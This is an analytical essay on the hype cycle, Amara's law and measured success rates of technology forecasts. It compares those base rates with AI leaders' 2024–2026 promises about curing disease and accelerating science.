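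The hype cycle chart began as a warning to companies not to buy too early. *Managed Channels in the Wild Sea of Hype*, a chapter from a book about hype in the digital economy, describes how it later became a guide to timing investments. The trough, once a stage to avoid, became a good time to buy, which makes sense only if most technologies in it will recover.

Linden and Fenn wrote that "most technologies will inevitably progress through the pattern of overenthusiasm and disillusionment", but they listed many exceptions. Instant messaging and text messages had skipped both the peak and the trough. "Phoenix" technologies repeat the cycle, and their examples included artificial intelligence, which had already been through the slumps of the 1970s and late 1980s. "Ghost" technologies work but attract too few customers, and others are replaced by competitors. A normal technology takes five to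 eight years to complete the cycle, while a slow one may take two decades.

The ghosts included video on demand, which is now how many people watch television. With this many exceptions, almost any history would fit the model, so a fair test has to use the simple version, in which a technology goes through all the stages in order.

### Following technologies from chart to chart

In 2016, the technology investor Michael Mullany looked for a review of Gartner's old charts, found none and did one himself, as he explains in Machine Learning Times' *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016). He examined all 17 yearly charts of emerging technologies from 2000 to 2016 to see whether the technologies moved along the curve as Gartner's model predicts. Velcro City's *Hype cycles, heroic journeys and the wizards of innovation* quotes his conclusion that "the median technology doesn’t obey the Hype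 Cycle".

The technologies on the first hype cycle chart, from 1995, had very different fates. Object-oriented programming, a way of organising software, became so common that people stopped noticing it. Emergent computing disappeared from public view. Speech recognition seemed almost ready but took decades to mature.

Mullany thinks the cycle seems familiar because people unconsciously remember past predictions as better than they were, and remember the technologies that succeeded, since they still use them. Selection bias affects famous promises in general, but here it favours success. Someone who thinks of the railways and the internet will recall a bubble, a crash and eventual success, but not the technologies that never recovered from a crash.

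In August 2024, The Economist's *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* extended Mullany's work using Gartner's data and its own calculations. Perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies went from innovation through excitement and despondency to wide use. Of those that fell into the trough, six in ten did not recover. Cloud computing, solar power and social media became popular without a general collapse. Interest in Web3 (a proposed internet built on blockchains), home 3D printers and carbon nanotubes collapsed and had not really returned.

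This method favours Gartner in one respect. Gartner's analysts believed in the cycle, decided by consensus where each technology went, and could place it only on the curve. Even so, few technologies on their charts completed the cycle.

### How many technologies fall

The Economist's two figures imply a third. Let $F$ be the share of all the technologies that fell into the trough. If four in ten of those recovered, and the ones that recovered make up a fifth of the total, then

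$$F \times 0.4 = 0.2, \quad \text{so} \quad F = 0.5$$

Out of 100 technologies, then, 50 slumped, of which 20 recovered and 30 did not. The other 50 never slumped.

This calculation assumes that both figures cover the same technologies and that "rising again" means reaching wide use. If some technologies began to recover but never reached wide use, fewer than four in ten of those that fell completed the cycle, and more than half of all the technologies must have fallen. The "fifth" is also approximate. About 38 of the 100 technologies would have fallen if the true share were 15 percent, and about 63 if it were 25 percent.

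The figure of six in ten also depends on when the counting stopped. Linden and Fenn estimate that a slow technology can take twenty years to complete the cycle. One that fell into the trough in 2015 would still have had plenty of time left to recover in 2024, but would have been counted as not recovering. Six in ten therefore probably slightly overstates the share that never recover.

Even so, the hype cycle is a poor reason for confidence. Gerard notes that Bitcoin's promoters often use the chart to explain away a crash. He calls this especially silly in the trough, when nobody yet has evidence that the technology will recover. On The Economist's figures, a technology that has slumped has about a 40 percent chance of recovering, if nothing else is known about it.

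The two figures don't show whether a slump is a bad sign, because they leave out how many of the 50 technologies without a slump came into wide use. If 20 of them did, they succeeded as often as the technologies that slumped. If 45 did, the technologies that slumped succeeded less than half as often.

### Problems with the charts as data

Two academic studies also used Gartner's records. Steinert and Leifer (2010), in *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach*, combined reports from several years to follow technologies over time. Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, searched Gartner's databases for technologies that had gone through a peak, a disappointment and a recovery, and found what they call "incongruences". They suggested that researchers could study hype within ordinary life-cycle models, without necessarily keeping Gartner's. The two studies share an author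 and cover the same sector and years, so they amount to roughly one test.

The weaknesses of Gartner's charts affect all of these tests. One is that Gartner has labelled the vertical axis both "visibility" and "expectations", which Shi and Herniman (2023), in *The role of expectation in innovation evolution*, regard as one of the model's main limitations. Visibility and expectations can move in opposite directions. When one of General Motors' driverless taxis dragged a pedestrian in October 2023, press coverage of driverless cars rose while expectations fell. A researcher who measured hype by counting news articles would have recorded a surge that month.

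Analysts also use different evidence to place technologies at different stages of the curve. Linden and Fenn say that analysts rely mainly on hype in the early stages, and less on it once they have evidence about performance and adoption. The curve therefore mostly measures talk about a technology during the first hump and purchases of it during the later rise. A dip between the two could appear simply because analysts switched measures.

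Gartner also chooses which technologies appear on its main chart, picking a few dozen from the more than 2,000 technologies and other topics it profiles each year (Gartner, 2025). It picks those it considers most important for its customers, which tend to be ones people are already excited about. Slumps are therefore probably more common on the chart than among new technologies in general, many of which never get enough attention for a slump to follow.

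Technologies can also leave the chart without failing. BigDATAwire's *Gartner Shuffles the Technology Deck with Latest ‘Hype Cycle’ Report* (2021) lists some that Gartner dropped between 2020 and 2021, including two-way brain-machine interfaces, DNA computing, health passports and carbon-based transistors. These can't all have failed or matured within twelve months. Other technologies join the chart late. Smartphones first appeared on it in 2006, already on the slope of enlightenment, so the charts don't show whether they had a peak. Anyone using the charts to track a technology has to decide what happened in the years it was missing.

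Name changes cause a similar problem. In the late 1990s, companies that rented out software over the internet called themselves application service providers. The label fell out of favour, but the business thrived as "software as a service", as The Irish Times' *Charting innovations' path along the 'Hype Cycle'* notes. A researcher who tracks technologies by name would record one that died and another that succeeded. Suppose 60 of 100 fallen technologies seem never to return, but 10 of those came back under new names. The true recovery rate would be 50 percent, not 40.

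Renaming technologies and counting slow ones as failures both make the cycle look rarer than it is, while Gartner's preference for exciting technologies makes slumps look more common than they are. These errors partly offset each other, but nobody has measured them, so the true share could easily be a tenth or a third instead of a fifth. For most technologies to follow the cycle, the estimate of a fifth would have to be too low by a factor of more than two.

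### Biofuels and fuel cells

Researchers who study one industry at a time have often found hype. The largest such study that Shi and Herniman discuss, by Floortje Alkemade and Roald Suurs in 2012, examined biofuels in the Netherlands from 2000 to 2008. They collected several thousand public statements about what biofuels would do, including promises, targets and expressions of doubt, and found signs of a hype cycle in all three technologies they examined.

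This is a better measure than press coverage, because a statement of doubt counts against a technology instead of adding to its fame. But eight years is too short to show whether a technology recovers. The researchers also chose to study a field with many public promises, as Kornelia Konrad and colleagues did when they studied how companies responded to the hype over fuel cells, which make electricity from hydrogen. Such studies are good evidence that hype exists and can collapse, but they can't show how often it does, because they leave out fields that attracted few promises.

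Shi and Herniman say that most academic work on the hype cycle has tried to confirm that it exists, usually by counting patents, articles or internet searches. Public interest in almost anything new, including songs and diets, rises and then falls. The interesting part of Gartner's claim is the recovery that follows, which has the weakest evidence.

### Why exaggeration can be useful

Sociologists who study expectations want to know what a promise does to the people who hear it, whether or not it comes true. Alkemade and Suurs argue that early in a technology's life, investors and governments base their decisions mainly on what they expect, because there is little performance to measure. Konrad and colleagues found that shared expectations also coordinate people who have never met, by giving them a common reference point.

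Hydrogen cars show why this matters. A carmaker has little reason to build them until there are filling stations, and nobody wants to build the stations until there are cars. Suppose a carmaker would gain $300 million if the stations appear and lose $100 million if they don't. If $p$ is the chance that they appear, its expected profit in millions is

$$300p - 100(1 - p)$$

This is positive only when $p$ is above 25 percent. At 20 percent the carmaker expects to lose $20 million, so it does nothing. If a minister's confident speech raises the carmaker's estimate to 40 percent, it expects to gain $60 million and starts building. Filling station owners may have heard the same speech and made the same calculation. The minister's forecast could have been far too optimistic when he made it and still have helped get the cars built.

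People who exaggerate a technology's prospects can benefit even if it fails, because the money comes before the result. The cancer campaigners, for instance, got the National Cancer Act five years before their deadline for a cure. Some short-run overestimates are therefore successful sales techniques rather than the errors of judgment that Amara's law describes.

Exaggerated promises can harm people who didn't make them. Shi and Herniman note that disappointing results, a rival technology or a fall in financial markets can make shared expectations collapse, and investors may then abandon good projects along with bad ones. Machine translation lost most of its American funding after such a disappointment in the 1960s. A more modest promise in 1954 might have attracted less money but kept it for longer.

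*Managed Channels in the Wild Sea of Hype* argues that hype has become more organised since the internet bubble of the late 1990s. Start-ups now brief firms such as Gartner privately on their plans, learn which claims analysts will accept, and describe their products to fit the analysts' categories. The chapter calls this "tamed" hype, unlike the "wild" kind that comes straight from an entrepreneur. It notes that researchers have yet to show how far companies base their decisions on this hype. The book ends with a call for a new field, "hype studies", that would follow promises through their whole life, not just the exciting early part.

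Such a field would have to account for the chart's own influence. If companies invest in a technology because Gartner has placed it near the end of the trough, their money may help it recover, and the chart will then look like a successful prediction. This may partly explain some of the recoveries in The Economist's fifth.

### The short run

The evidence supports the first half of Amara's law as a tendency. About half the technologies on Gartner's charts fell into disappointment, and the proportion among all new technologies is probably lower, because Gartner selects exciting ones. The promises with specific dates about nuclear capacity, chess computers, cancer and driverless cars were also mostly too early, though people remember them partly because they failed.

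The exceptions include the Human Genome Project, which finished its sequence early, and the first full-scale American nuclear power station, which opened on time. In both cases, the people who made the promise controlled the work needed to keep it. The worst short-run forecasts, such as those for Concorde's sales, depended on what other people would buy, which fits Digitopoly's explanation. But AI researchers in the 1950s overestimated what they could produce themselves, so obstacles to adoption aren't the whole explanation.

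The "we" in Amara's law also covers both promoters and cautious officials, who often make opposite mistakes. The International Energy Agency's 2009 projection for solar power proved too low within seven years, which is the short run for most energy technologies.

### The long run

The second half has much less support. Gartner's charts can't test it directly, because they record how people feel about a technology, not how large an effect they expect it to have. In Gartner's drawing, the plateau is lower than the first peak. A technology that follows the curve recovers from its slump without living up to the original excitement, so the hype cycle implies at most that people gave up on it too soon, not that they underestimated it at the start.

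Some of the record fits Amara's law. Drell and Adamson, for example, greatly underestimated how much genome sequencing scientists would do by 2020. But they also expected far too many new drugs over the same twenty years, and the long-range forecasts for nuclear power were much too high. Contrary to Amara's law, Collins's forecasts for 2010 did better than his harder ones for 2020.

Unforeseen effects make scoring harder still. Digitopoly argues that nobody in 1995 could have designed the commercial internet of 2025, because no single person had the knowledge it required. In a sense, a forecaster who missed an effect nobody had imagined did underestimate the technology. But counting unexpected successes while forgetting promised results that never arrived would make nearly every surviving technology seem underestimated.

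Amara's law is most plausible when applied only to technologies that succeeded. That makes it useless for forecasting, because nobody knows in advance which technologies will succeed.

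## How often technology forecasts come true

A forecaster can estimate how often past predictions about technology came true by choosing a set of them without regard to how they turned out and scoring them all by the same rule. Famous cases and magazine lists of embarrassing predictions can't provide this rate because of selection bias. A list of 500 failures is compatible with a failure rate of 99 percent if forecasters made 505 predictions, and with a rate of 5 percent if they made 10,000.

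Few people have checked how often technology forecasts come true. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), a review for the funder Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser found that most arguments about whether long-range forecasting works rest on anecdotes. He explains that many old forecasts are too vague to score, and that the facts needed to check a precise one can be hard to find. Existing studies therefore cover only the forecasts that someone could check, which may not be typical.

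*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976), one of the oldest studies of the subject, compared half a century of American predictions with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were on their way to coming true. Experts did no better in their own specialities than anyone else. Predictions about the effects of technologies were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technologies themselves, which suggests that it is harder to forecast whether a technology will bring benefits than whether it will work.

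### One hundred innovations for the year 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American research organisation, listed 100 innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight people with scientific and industrial experience rate each forecast on a five-point scale, from "Bingo" to "What were they thinking?" A forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was at least "Okay", the second-best grade. *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reports that about 45 percent met this standard.

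The forecasts the panel rated highest included cheap worldwide communication, business computers and satellite broadcasts to homes. It gave its lowest ratings to human hibernation, cheap missile defence and mining with nuclear explosives. About 80 percent of the forecasts in computing and communications were correct, compared with less than about 50 percent in every other field.

Kahn and Wiener had expected to do much better. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the estimates on their list. Muehlhauser considers whether they meant something weaker, but concludes that they were hugely overconfident, because they gave odds as high as five to one to a separate list of "less likely" innovations.

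### Right about the date

Albright's panel could give full marks to an innovation that arrived decades before 2000. In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) used a stricter rule, counting a forecast as successful only if the event happened within 30 percent of the forecast period on either side of the predicted date. A ten-year forecast made in 1990 would succeed only if the event came between 1997 and 2003. The rule is equivalent to a delay ratio between 0.7 and 1.3. The Human Genome Project would pass, but the 1957 chess prediction would fail, and the 2009 projection for solar power would also fail because the world reached that capacity too early.

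*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports that, by this rule, 38 or 39 percent of forecasts for the next ten years succeeded, but only 14 percent of longer ones did. Fye and colleagues found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods were best for predicting when.

In *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018), Carie Mullins, one of Fye's co-authors, later applied the rule to long-range forecasts from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000. Mullins extracted 769 forecasts and could check 435, of which 152, or 35 percent, succeeded. The rate was 37 percent for technology forecasts and 18 percent for economic ones. Forecasts based on numerical trends succeeded 48 percent of the time, compared with 16 percent for those based on expert opinion.

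Some of the expert forecasts failed in odd ways. In 1964 a panel predicted that soldiers would have a lightweight rocket weapon by 1984, although the bazooka had been in use since 1942. The panel may have meant something more advanced.

Mullins compared each method with a blind guess. If an event is equally likely to happen in any of 59 years, a guessed date will be close enough about 21 percent of the time. Mullins concludes that every method beat guessing, but the evidence doesn't support this for expert opinion, which scored lower than guessing. Mullins tested only whether each method did significantly worse than guessing, so a method could pass without being any better.

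Both studies found that forecasts were as likely to predict events too late as too early. This is compatible with the long delays in earlier sections because a timing error can be measured only if the event happens. In Mullins's final sample of 423 forecasts, 187 had not come true at any date. Some of these were about quantities such as a country's population in a given year, so they could not come true late. But leaving out predictions that have not yet come true makes forecasters look less optimistic than they were, as it does with delay ratios.

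Mullins also found no decline in accuracy at longer horizons, although Fye and colleagues had found a steep one. The difference may arise partly because Open Philanthropy chose Mullins's documents for their analytical rigour. The rule is also looser at longer horizons, allowing a window of 6 years for a ten-year forecast and 18 years for a thirty-year one.

### Weapons and science fiction writers

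Kott and Perconti, who worked at the US Army Research Laboratory, found a much higher average score, 0.76, for long-range forecasts. They took 81 predictions about military technology in 2020 from five works of the 1990s, one of them a novel. Ten senior Army scientists judged the predictions, giving partial credit to those that were half right.

The scoring rule was lenient. A forecast counted as entirely true if any technologically developed country had a system that had passed its tests, was on sale or was in experimental use. A single robot scout on trial in one such country would have been enough. The rule measured only whether the technology worked, so the forecasters could have scored well even if armies had bought almost none of the weapons. At least two of the forecasts were that something would not exist, such as laser weapons on ground vehicles or aircraft. But Kott and Perconti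 made the forecasters' task harder by deleting their caveats, so that "possible if research succeeds" became "will be available".

Forecasts about sensors, communications and other information technology averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65. Kott and Perconti note that this resembles Albright's result. Albright had suggested that computers and communications were easier to forecast because they were already getting steadily cheaper and more capable in 1967. Steady trends would also explain why extrapolation did well in Mullins's sample. Extrapolation helps only while the trend continues, and the nuclear forecasts of the 1970s went wrong when the trend stopped.

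Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, wanted to score predictions by people who were not famous for having been right. He chose the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, and asked the firm Arb Research to search their nonfiction for predictions. *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022) reports the results for forecasts at least 30 years ahead.

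| Writer | All predictions correct | Technology only | Difficult predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 44% of 52 | 73% of 15 | 48% of 21 |
| Clarke | 47% of 277 | 51% of 167 | 58% of 24 |
| Heinlein | 32% of 60 | 41% of 34 | 6% of 17 |

Asimov predicted in 1964 that by 2014 only uncrewed ships would have landed on Mars, and that people would read documents on their telephone screens. He also expected ground vehicles to hover. The three writers were right 44 percent of the time, excluding 69 ambiguous predictions, or 37 percent if those are counted as wrong. Most of the predictions had no clear date, so Arb usually assigned them the author's average time horizon.

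Karnofsky thinks people often get 40 to 50 percent of their interesting predictions right, and look foolish mainly because they express too much confidence. He had a stake in this, since he was defending his own AI forecasts against the objection that nobody can see that far ahead. But his point about confidence is a good one, because a person who gives ten surprising predictions a 45 percent chance each and gets four or five right has done well. Kahn and Wiener got a similar share right but had expected to get nearly all of them right.

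Measured accuracy also depends on who scores the forecasts. In 1949, Heinlein predicted that space travel would come in much less than fifty years. Arb marked this wrong, and one of Karnofsky's readers objected. Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth in 1961, so the score depends on whether "space travel" means one pilot or paying passengers. Published estimates of the futurist Ray Kurzweil's accuracy range from 7 percent to 86 percent.

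### Comparing the scores

| Study | Forecasts scored | What counted as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wise | American predictions, 1890–1940 | Fulfilled or on the way | Under 50% |
| Albright | 100 | Average rating of "Okay" or better | About 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | About 300 | Within 30% of the promised time | 38–39% up to 10 years, 14% beyond |
| Mullins, technology only | 128 | Within 30% of the promised time | 37% |
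| Kott and Perconti | 81 | A system exists somewhere by 2020 | 76% |
| Karnofsky | 389 | Scorers judged it correct | 44% |

Much of the difference comes from what the forecasters had to get right, since it is easier to predict that a machine will exist somewhere by a deadline than to predict roughly when it will arrive. The subject matters too. More than half of the military forecasts concerned physical equipment, and these still scored 65 percent under the lenient rule. None of the studies could fully correct for difficulty, so someone who predicted that people would still catch colds in 2000 could easily score higher than someone who predicted the mobile phone.

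### Predictions of human-level AI

Most predictions of human-level AI can't yet be scored this way because their deadlines haven't passed. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala instead looked for patterns in 95 dated predictions. Many put human-level AI 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made, and experts' dates were much like those of non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expertise helped little.

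This became popular evidence that AI is always about 20 years away. But published predictions tend to be more optimistic than the views of researchers in general, as the 1972 survey of computer scientists suggested. Katja Grace's research group, AI Impacts, corrected the data and split up the "experts" category, which had hidden a disagreement. People working specifically on human-level AI gave substantially earlier dates than other AI researchers.

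Muehlhauser also found that about 70 percent of the individual AI forecasts in a collection he reviewed came from the earliest AI scientists, a tight-knit group of futurists that emerged in the 1990s, or people whom one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012. Members of such groups read and influence one another, so twenty similar forecasts from them are much weaker evidence than twenty similar forecasts made independently.

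### Forecasts that AI overtook

Since 2021, AI has progressed faster than many forecasters expected. That year Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned professional forecasters to predict the best scores on four AI tests by June 2022. On a set of competition mathematics problems, they expected 12.7 percent and the best model got 50.3. On a broad exam covering 57 subjects, they expected 57.1 percent and the best model got 67.5. Progress was slightly faster than they expected on video recognition and slower on making image recognition hard to fool. Steinhardt chose the tests beforehand and reported all four results, so they are better evidence than examples picked because they were surprising.

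In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for AI experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records on shorter-range questions. The superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6 percent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that level in July 2025. AI researchers' median forecast for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people also moved, from 2060 in a 2022 survey to 2047 a year later.

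Ajeya Cotra's forecasts show how such errors arise. In 2020 she estimated when computers would be powerful enough to train an AI that could transform the economy. Her assumptions about spending and the price of computing were close. But she assumed that better methods would make training about 30 percent more efficient each year, and the actual improvement was about 200 percent. Over five years, the first rate would make training 3.7 times as efficient, and the second 243 times. She had relied mainly on data from an older image-recognition task, where researchers had less room for improvement. She had also said that she was least sure of her assumption about efficiency.

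Her next miss came much sooner. METR, a research organisation where Cotra now works, estimates an AI model's "time horizon", which is the length of software task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task would take a human expert. In January 2026 the longest time horizon was about five hours. The trend since 2019 implied somewhat under 20 hours by the end of the year, and Cotra forecast 24. In February a new model reached about 12 hours, with a plausible range of 5 to 66. In *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), she wrote that her forecast already felt "much too conservative" and raised it to over 100 hours.

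It may be impossible to score either number. Wiblin explains in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that by July the best models had become too capable for METR's tests. He had just published an account of why experts were becoming more pessimistic, which he calls possibly the worst-timed thing he has ever made. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy had said that AI agents would need another decade to work properly, but two months later he was comparing them to a powerful alien tool. Yet a broad index of test results showed AI advancing at least as fast in late 2025 as it ever had, so opinion had changed more than the technology. Wiblin also points out that METR's tasks are unusually well defined, and that AI still struggled to run a shop.

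At least one recent forecast was too fast. In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. In early 2026 they graded its predictions for 2025 and found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, a delay ratio of roughly 1.5. That figure averaged categories of predictions. Averaging the 15 individual predictions gave 75 percent, because seven of them were about computing power. Kokotajlo and colleagues were grading their own forecast, but they had made specific predictions and published the ones they got wrong.

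### Apollo and the COVID-19 vaccines

Some promises of rapid progress come true. On 25 May 1961, President Kennedy asked Congress to commit to landing a man on the Moon and returning him safely before the end of the decade. The United States then had about 15 minutes of human spaceflight experience. Apollo 11 returned on 24 July 1969, which gives a delay ratio (actual time divided by promised time) of 0.95.

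NASA had more to build on than those 15 minutes of spaceflight. The physics was well understood, and engineers had been working on the engine for the Moon rocket's first stage since the 1950s. NASA then paid different companies to build the rocket, the command ship and the lander at the same time. To save more time, it tested all three stages of the rocket together on the first flight instead of adding them one by one. NASA's budget peaked at more than 4 percent of federal spending. Haste also contributed to a fire that killed three astronauts during a ground test in 1967.

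COVID-19 vaccines arrived even earlier relative to their forecast. In early March 2020 Anthony Fauci, the US government's leading infectious disease scientist, said that a vaccine would take a year to a year and a half. The fastest previous vaccine, for mumps, took about four years. Britain authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine on 2 December, nine months after Fauci spoke. Measured against his upper estimate, the delay ratio is 0.5.

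Researchers had already learned from related coronaviruses how to hold the virus's spike protein in the shape that best trains the immune system, and they had lipid nanoparticles to deliver the RNA. Companies overlapped trial stages that they usually run one after another. Governments paid for factories and ordered hundreds of millions of doses before anyone knew which vaccines worked. A vaccine trial has to wait until enough volunteers fall ill, and the virus was spreading so fast that Pfizer's trial of about 44,000 people recorded 170 Covid-19 cases within months.

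Supplying the vaccine took longer than proving that it worked. The American programme aimed to deliver 300 million doses by January 2021 but reached that number around the end of April, a delay ratio of about 1.4.

Both projects had a precise end point, earlier science to build on, enough money to do several things at once, and a government that would buy the result. Listing what two successes share is weak evidence, however, so it helps to look at failures with some of the same advantages. Concorde had a precise goal, sound science and public money, but only two state airlines bought it. The search for an HIV vaccine has had a clear goal, generous funding and eager buyers, but not the science it needed. In 1984 the US health secretary, Margaret Heckler, hoped to have a vaccine ready for testing in about two years, and there is still no approved one. Researchers knew that the immune system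 could defeat the COVID-19 virus because most people recover from it, but hardly anyone clears HIV without treatment, and HIV mutates far faster.

The Apollo and vaccine promises were also each about a single result. Kennedy didn't promise cheap or frequent trips to the Moon, and nobody has landed there since 1972.

### What base rate is defensible?

A reasonable base rate is 35 to 50 percent for a specific forecast, made at least ten years ahead, that a technology will work by about a stated date. Albright's, Mullins's and Karnofsky's results all fall within that range. Fye and colleagues found a rate of 14 percent, which shows that less careful forecasts can do much worse, especially under a strict rule about dates. Forecasts about computing and communications have done better, with 80 percent or more coming true in the two studies that separated out information technology.

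Compressed-progress promises probably come true less often, because they require progress faster than the existing trend. No study has collected a fair sample of them. The closest evidence is the difficult predictions of the three science fiction writers, of which 40 percent came true, and Kurzweil's predictions for 2019, of which almost three were false for every one that was true. A success rate of 15 to 40 percent fits this evidence, though that range is a judgment. The rate should be near 40 percent for promises with the advantages of Apollo and near 15 percent for those that depend on science nobody has done yet.

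That range applies to forecasts that a technology will work. There is no comparable figure for promises of longer lives, cheaper power or faster economic growth. Wise found that people predict such effects less accurately than they predict the technology itself, and economic forecasts did worst in Mullins's sample. The base rate for promised benefits should therefore be lower.

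## AI claims of 2024 to 2026 compared with the record

The leaders of AI companies are making broader promises than most of the forecasters in these studies did. They expect progress to speed up across whole fields of science, and nearly all their deadlines fall in the 2030s, so nobody can score them yet. But the four tests can already show how far AI has come, and both sides have well-developed arguments about whether it will repeat the history of earlier technologies.

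### What they promised

Amodei's 2024 essay has the most detailed argument. He thinks that a few discoveries drive most progress in biology, especially tools such as CRISPR and genome sequencing, and guesses that biologists make about one of these a year. Small groups make them, often the same people repeatedly, and often years later than they could have. Biologists knew about CRISPR in bacteria from the 1980s but took another 25 years to realize it could be used to edit genes. Amodei concludes that a shortage of talent limits the number of these discoveries. "Powerful AI" would supply a lot more talent, so he expects at least ten times as many.

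He allows for slow experiments by assuming that most big discoveries don't depend on one another, so researchers could pursue many at once. He assumes trials take about a year per drug from start to finish if the drug works very well, with only "a few tries" at each problem. He thought powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026. If it arrives at the end of that year, his final deadline is the end of 2036.

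He listed results including 95 percent fewer cancer cases and deaths, cures for most mental illness, and a lifespan of 150 years. He warned that the list would "almost certainly prove wrong in the details".

Amodei made a shorter and stronger version of the claim in a video for investors in Anthropic's share offering, released on 10 November 2026. *Doctors push back on Amodei's claim AI will end cancer* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he said four diseases, including cancer, would be "relics of the past" in less than a decade. The deadline is about the same as in his 2024 essay, but it no longer depends on powerful AI arriving first. He also dropped the exceptions he made in 2024, when he expected some rare cancers to persist, thought existing damage from Alzheimer's might be very hard to reverse, and promised only better treatment for heart disease.

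Three months before the video, Amodei had written that AI companies, including his own, hadn't yet delivered on their "big promises to benefit the world" (Constantin, 2026, *Dario Amodei admits AI companies have not delivered on their promises*).

The American cancer death rate has recently fallen by 1.5 percent a year. A century at that pace would cut it by 78 percent, which would still leave about 138,000 deaths a year in a population like today's. Cutting the rate by 95 percent in ten years, as Amodei envisions, would require it to fall by 26 percent every year. That would take treatments far better than those behind the present trend.

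Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told *60 Minutes* in 2025 that AI could help cure all disease, "maybe within the next decade or so". *We Need a Cure for AI Health Hype* (Huffington, 2026) quotes him alongside a post in which Amodei said it would be possible to cure most human disease in about 5 to 10 years.

Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025) that "intelligence too cheap to meter is well within grasp", reusing Strauss's phrase about electricity. He expected the cost of intelligence to eventually fall to near the cost of the electricity it uses, once machines can build data centres. But people still pay for electricity by the kilowatt-hour, so intelligence at that price would still be worth metering.

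The researchers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse make the broadest claim in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They consider it more likely than not that AI will bring a century of technological progress in a decade, unless the world agrees to slow down. The decade begins soon after AI can do almost all the thinking that research requires, which they expect within twenty years, so their forecast could be met as late as about 2055. Because the forecast is an average over all technologies, they point out that it could come true even if medicine made no progress, as long as fields such as mathematics and computer science advanced enough.

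| Promise | Countdown starts | Final deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, 2024: 50 to 100 years of biology | When powerful AI exists | 10 years later |
| Hassabis, 2025: cures for all disease, "maybe" | 2025 | About 2035 |
| Altman, 2025: intelligence too cheap to meter | No date | None |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025: a century of technology | Soon after AI matches human researchers | 10 years later |
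| Amodei, November 2026: four diseases "relics of the past" | November 2026 | November 2036 |

Many experts rejected the claims about disease. Karl Lauterbach, Germany's former health minister, called the November timeline impossible, and Marcus (2026), in *Eli Lilly CEO becomes latest to push back*, called the part about mental illness "absolute fantasy". The cardiologist Eric Topol had already said there was "no precedent" for new drugs changing everything in five or ten years. Topol is right about the record, but Amodei argues that AI would be a new kind of cause.

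### Optimists and pessimists agree about speed

Many of the people who warn about AI expect the same acceleration. Amodei's essay on the risks, *The Adolescence of Technology*, repeats the definition of powerful AI from his essay on the benefits. In *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicts that automated researchers could fit a decade of progress in AI methods into a year or less, and he stresses that the result would be both powerful and dangerous.

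MacAskill and Moorhouse also wrote their paper mainly as a warning. They fear new weapons and AI-enabled dictatorships. They also doubt that governments could make good decisions at ten times the usual speed, at which the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours.

The survey *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) asked AI researchers how likely technological progress was to become dramatically faster after machines could outperform people at every task. The median answer was 20 percent within two years of that point and 80 percent within thirty. So most of them expected the acceleration eventually, but later than Amodei or Aschenbrenner does.

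Someone who discounts promises about AI because earlier technologies were late should also discount warnings that depend on the same speed, though probably by less. A company has to run trials, win approval and find customers before a new drug helps anyone, while someone who wants to build a weapon can skip most of those steps.

### The four tests in late 2026

AI works extremely well in mathematics, where compressed progress is already happening. Besides the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, about 10,000 OpenAI agents took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, which had carried a million-dollar prize since 2000. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that the agents proved the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof that VP ≠ VNP, a statement about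 the limits of efficient calculation that had been open since the 1970s. In *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow called it the year's most important result in his field so far. Altman was right that 2026 would probably bring systems capable of "novel insights".

AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, is another strong example, this time from biology. It has produced more than 200 million structures, and MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that experiments would have needed 80 years to match one year of its output. This exaggerates the gain, because nobody would have paid to study most of those proteins in a laboratory, and experiments reveal details that AlphaFold's predictions leave out. But AlphaFold still greatly sped up one step in research. *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade* (Mion, September 2026)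 reported that Claude had found a molecular machine that may be a new way to edit genes. If laboratories confirm this, it would be the kind of discovery Amodei's argument relies on, though the argument requires about ten a year.

Amodei's definition of powerful AI requires a system better than the most capable people at anything they can do on a computer, and such a system probably hasn't arrived. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, OpenAI (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46 percent of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, without human help.

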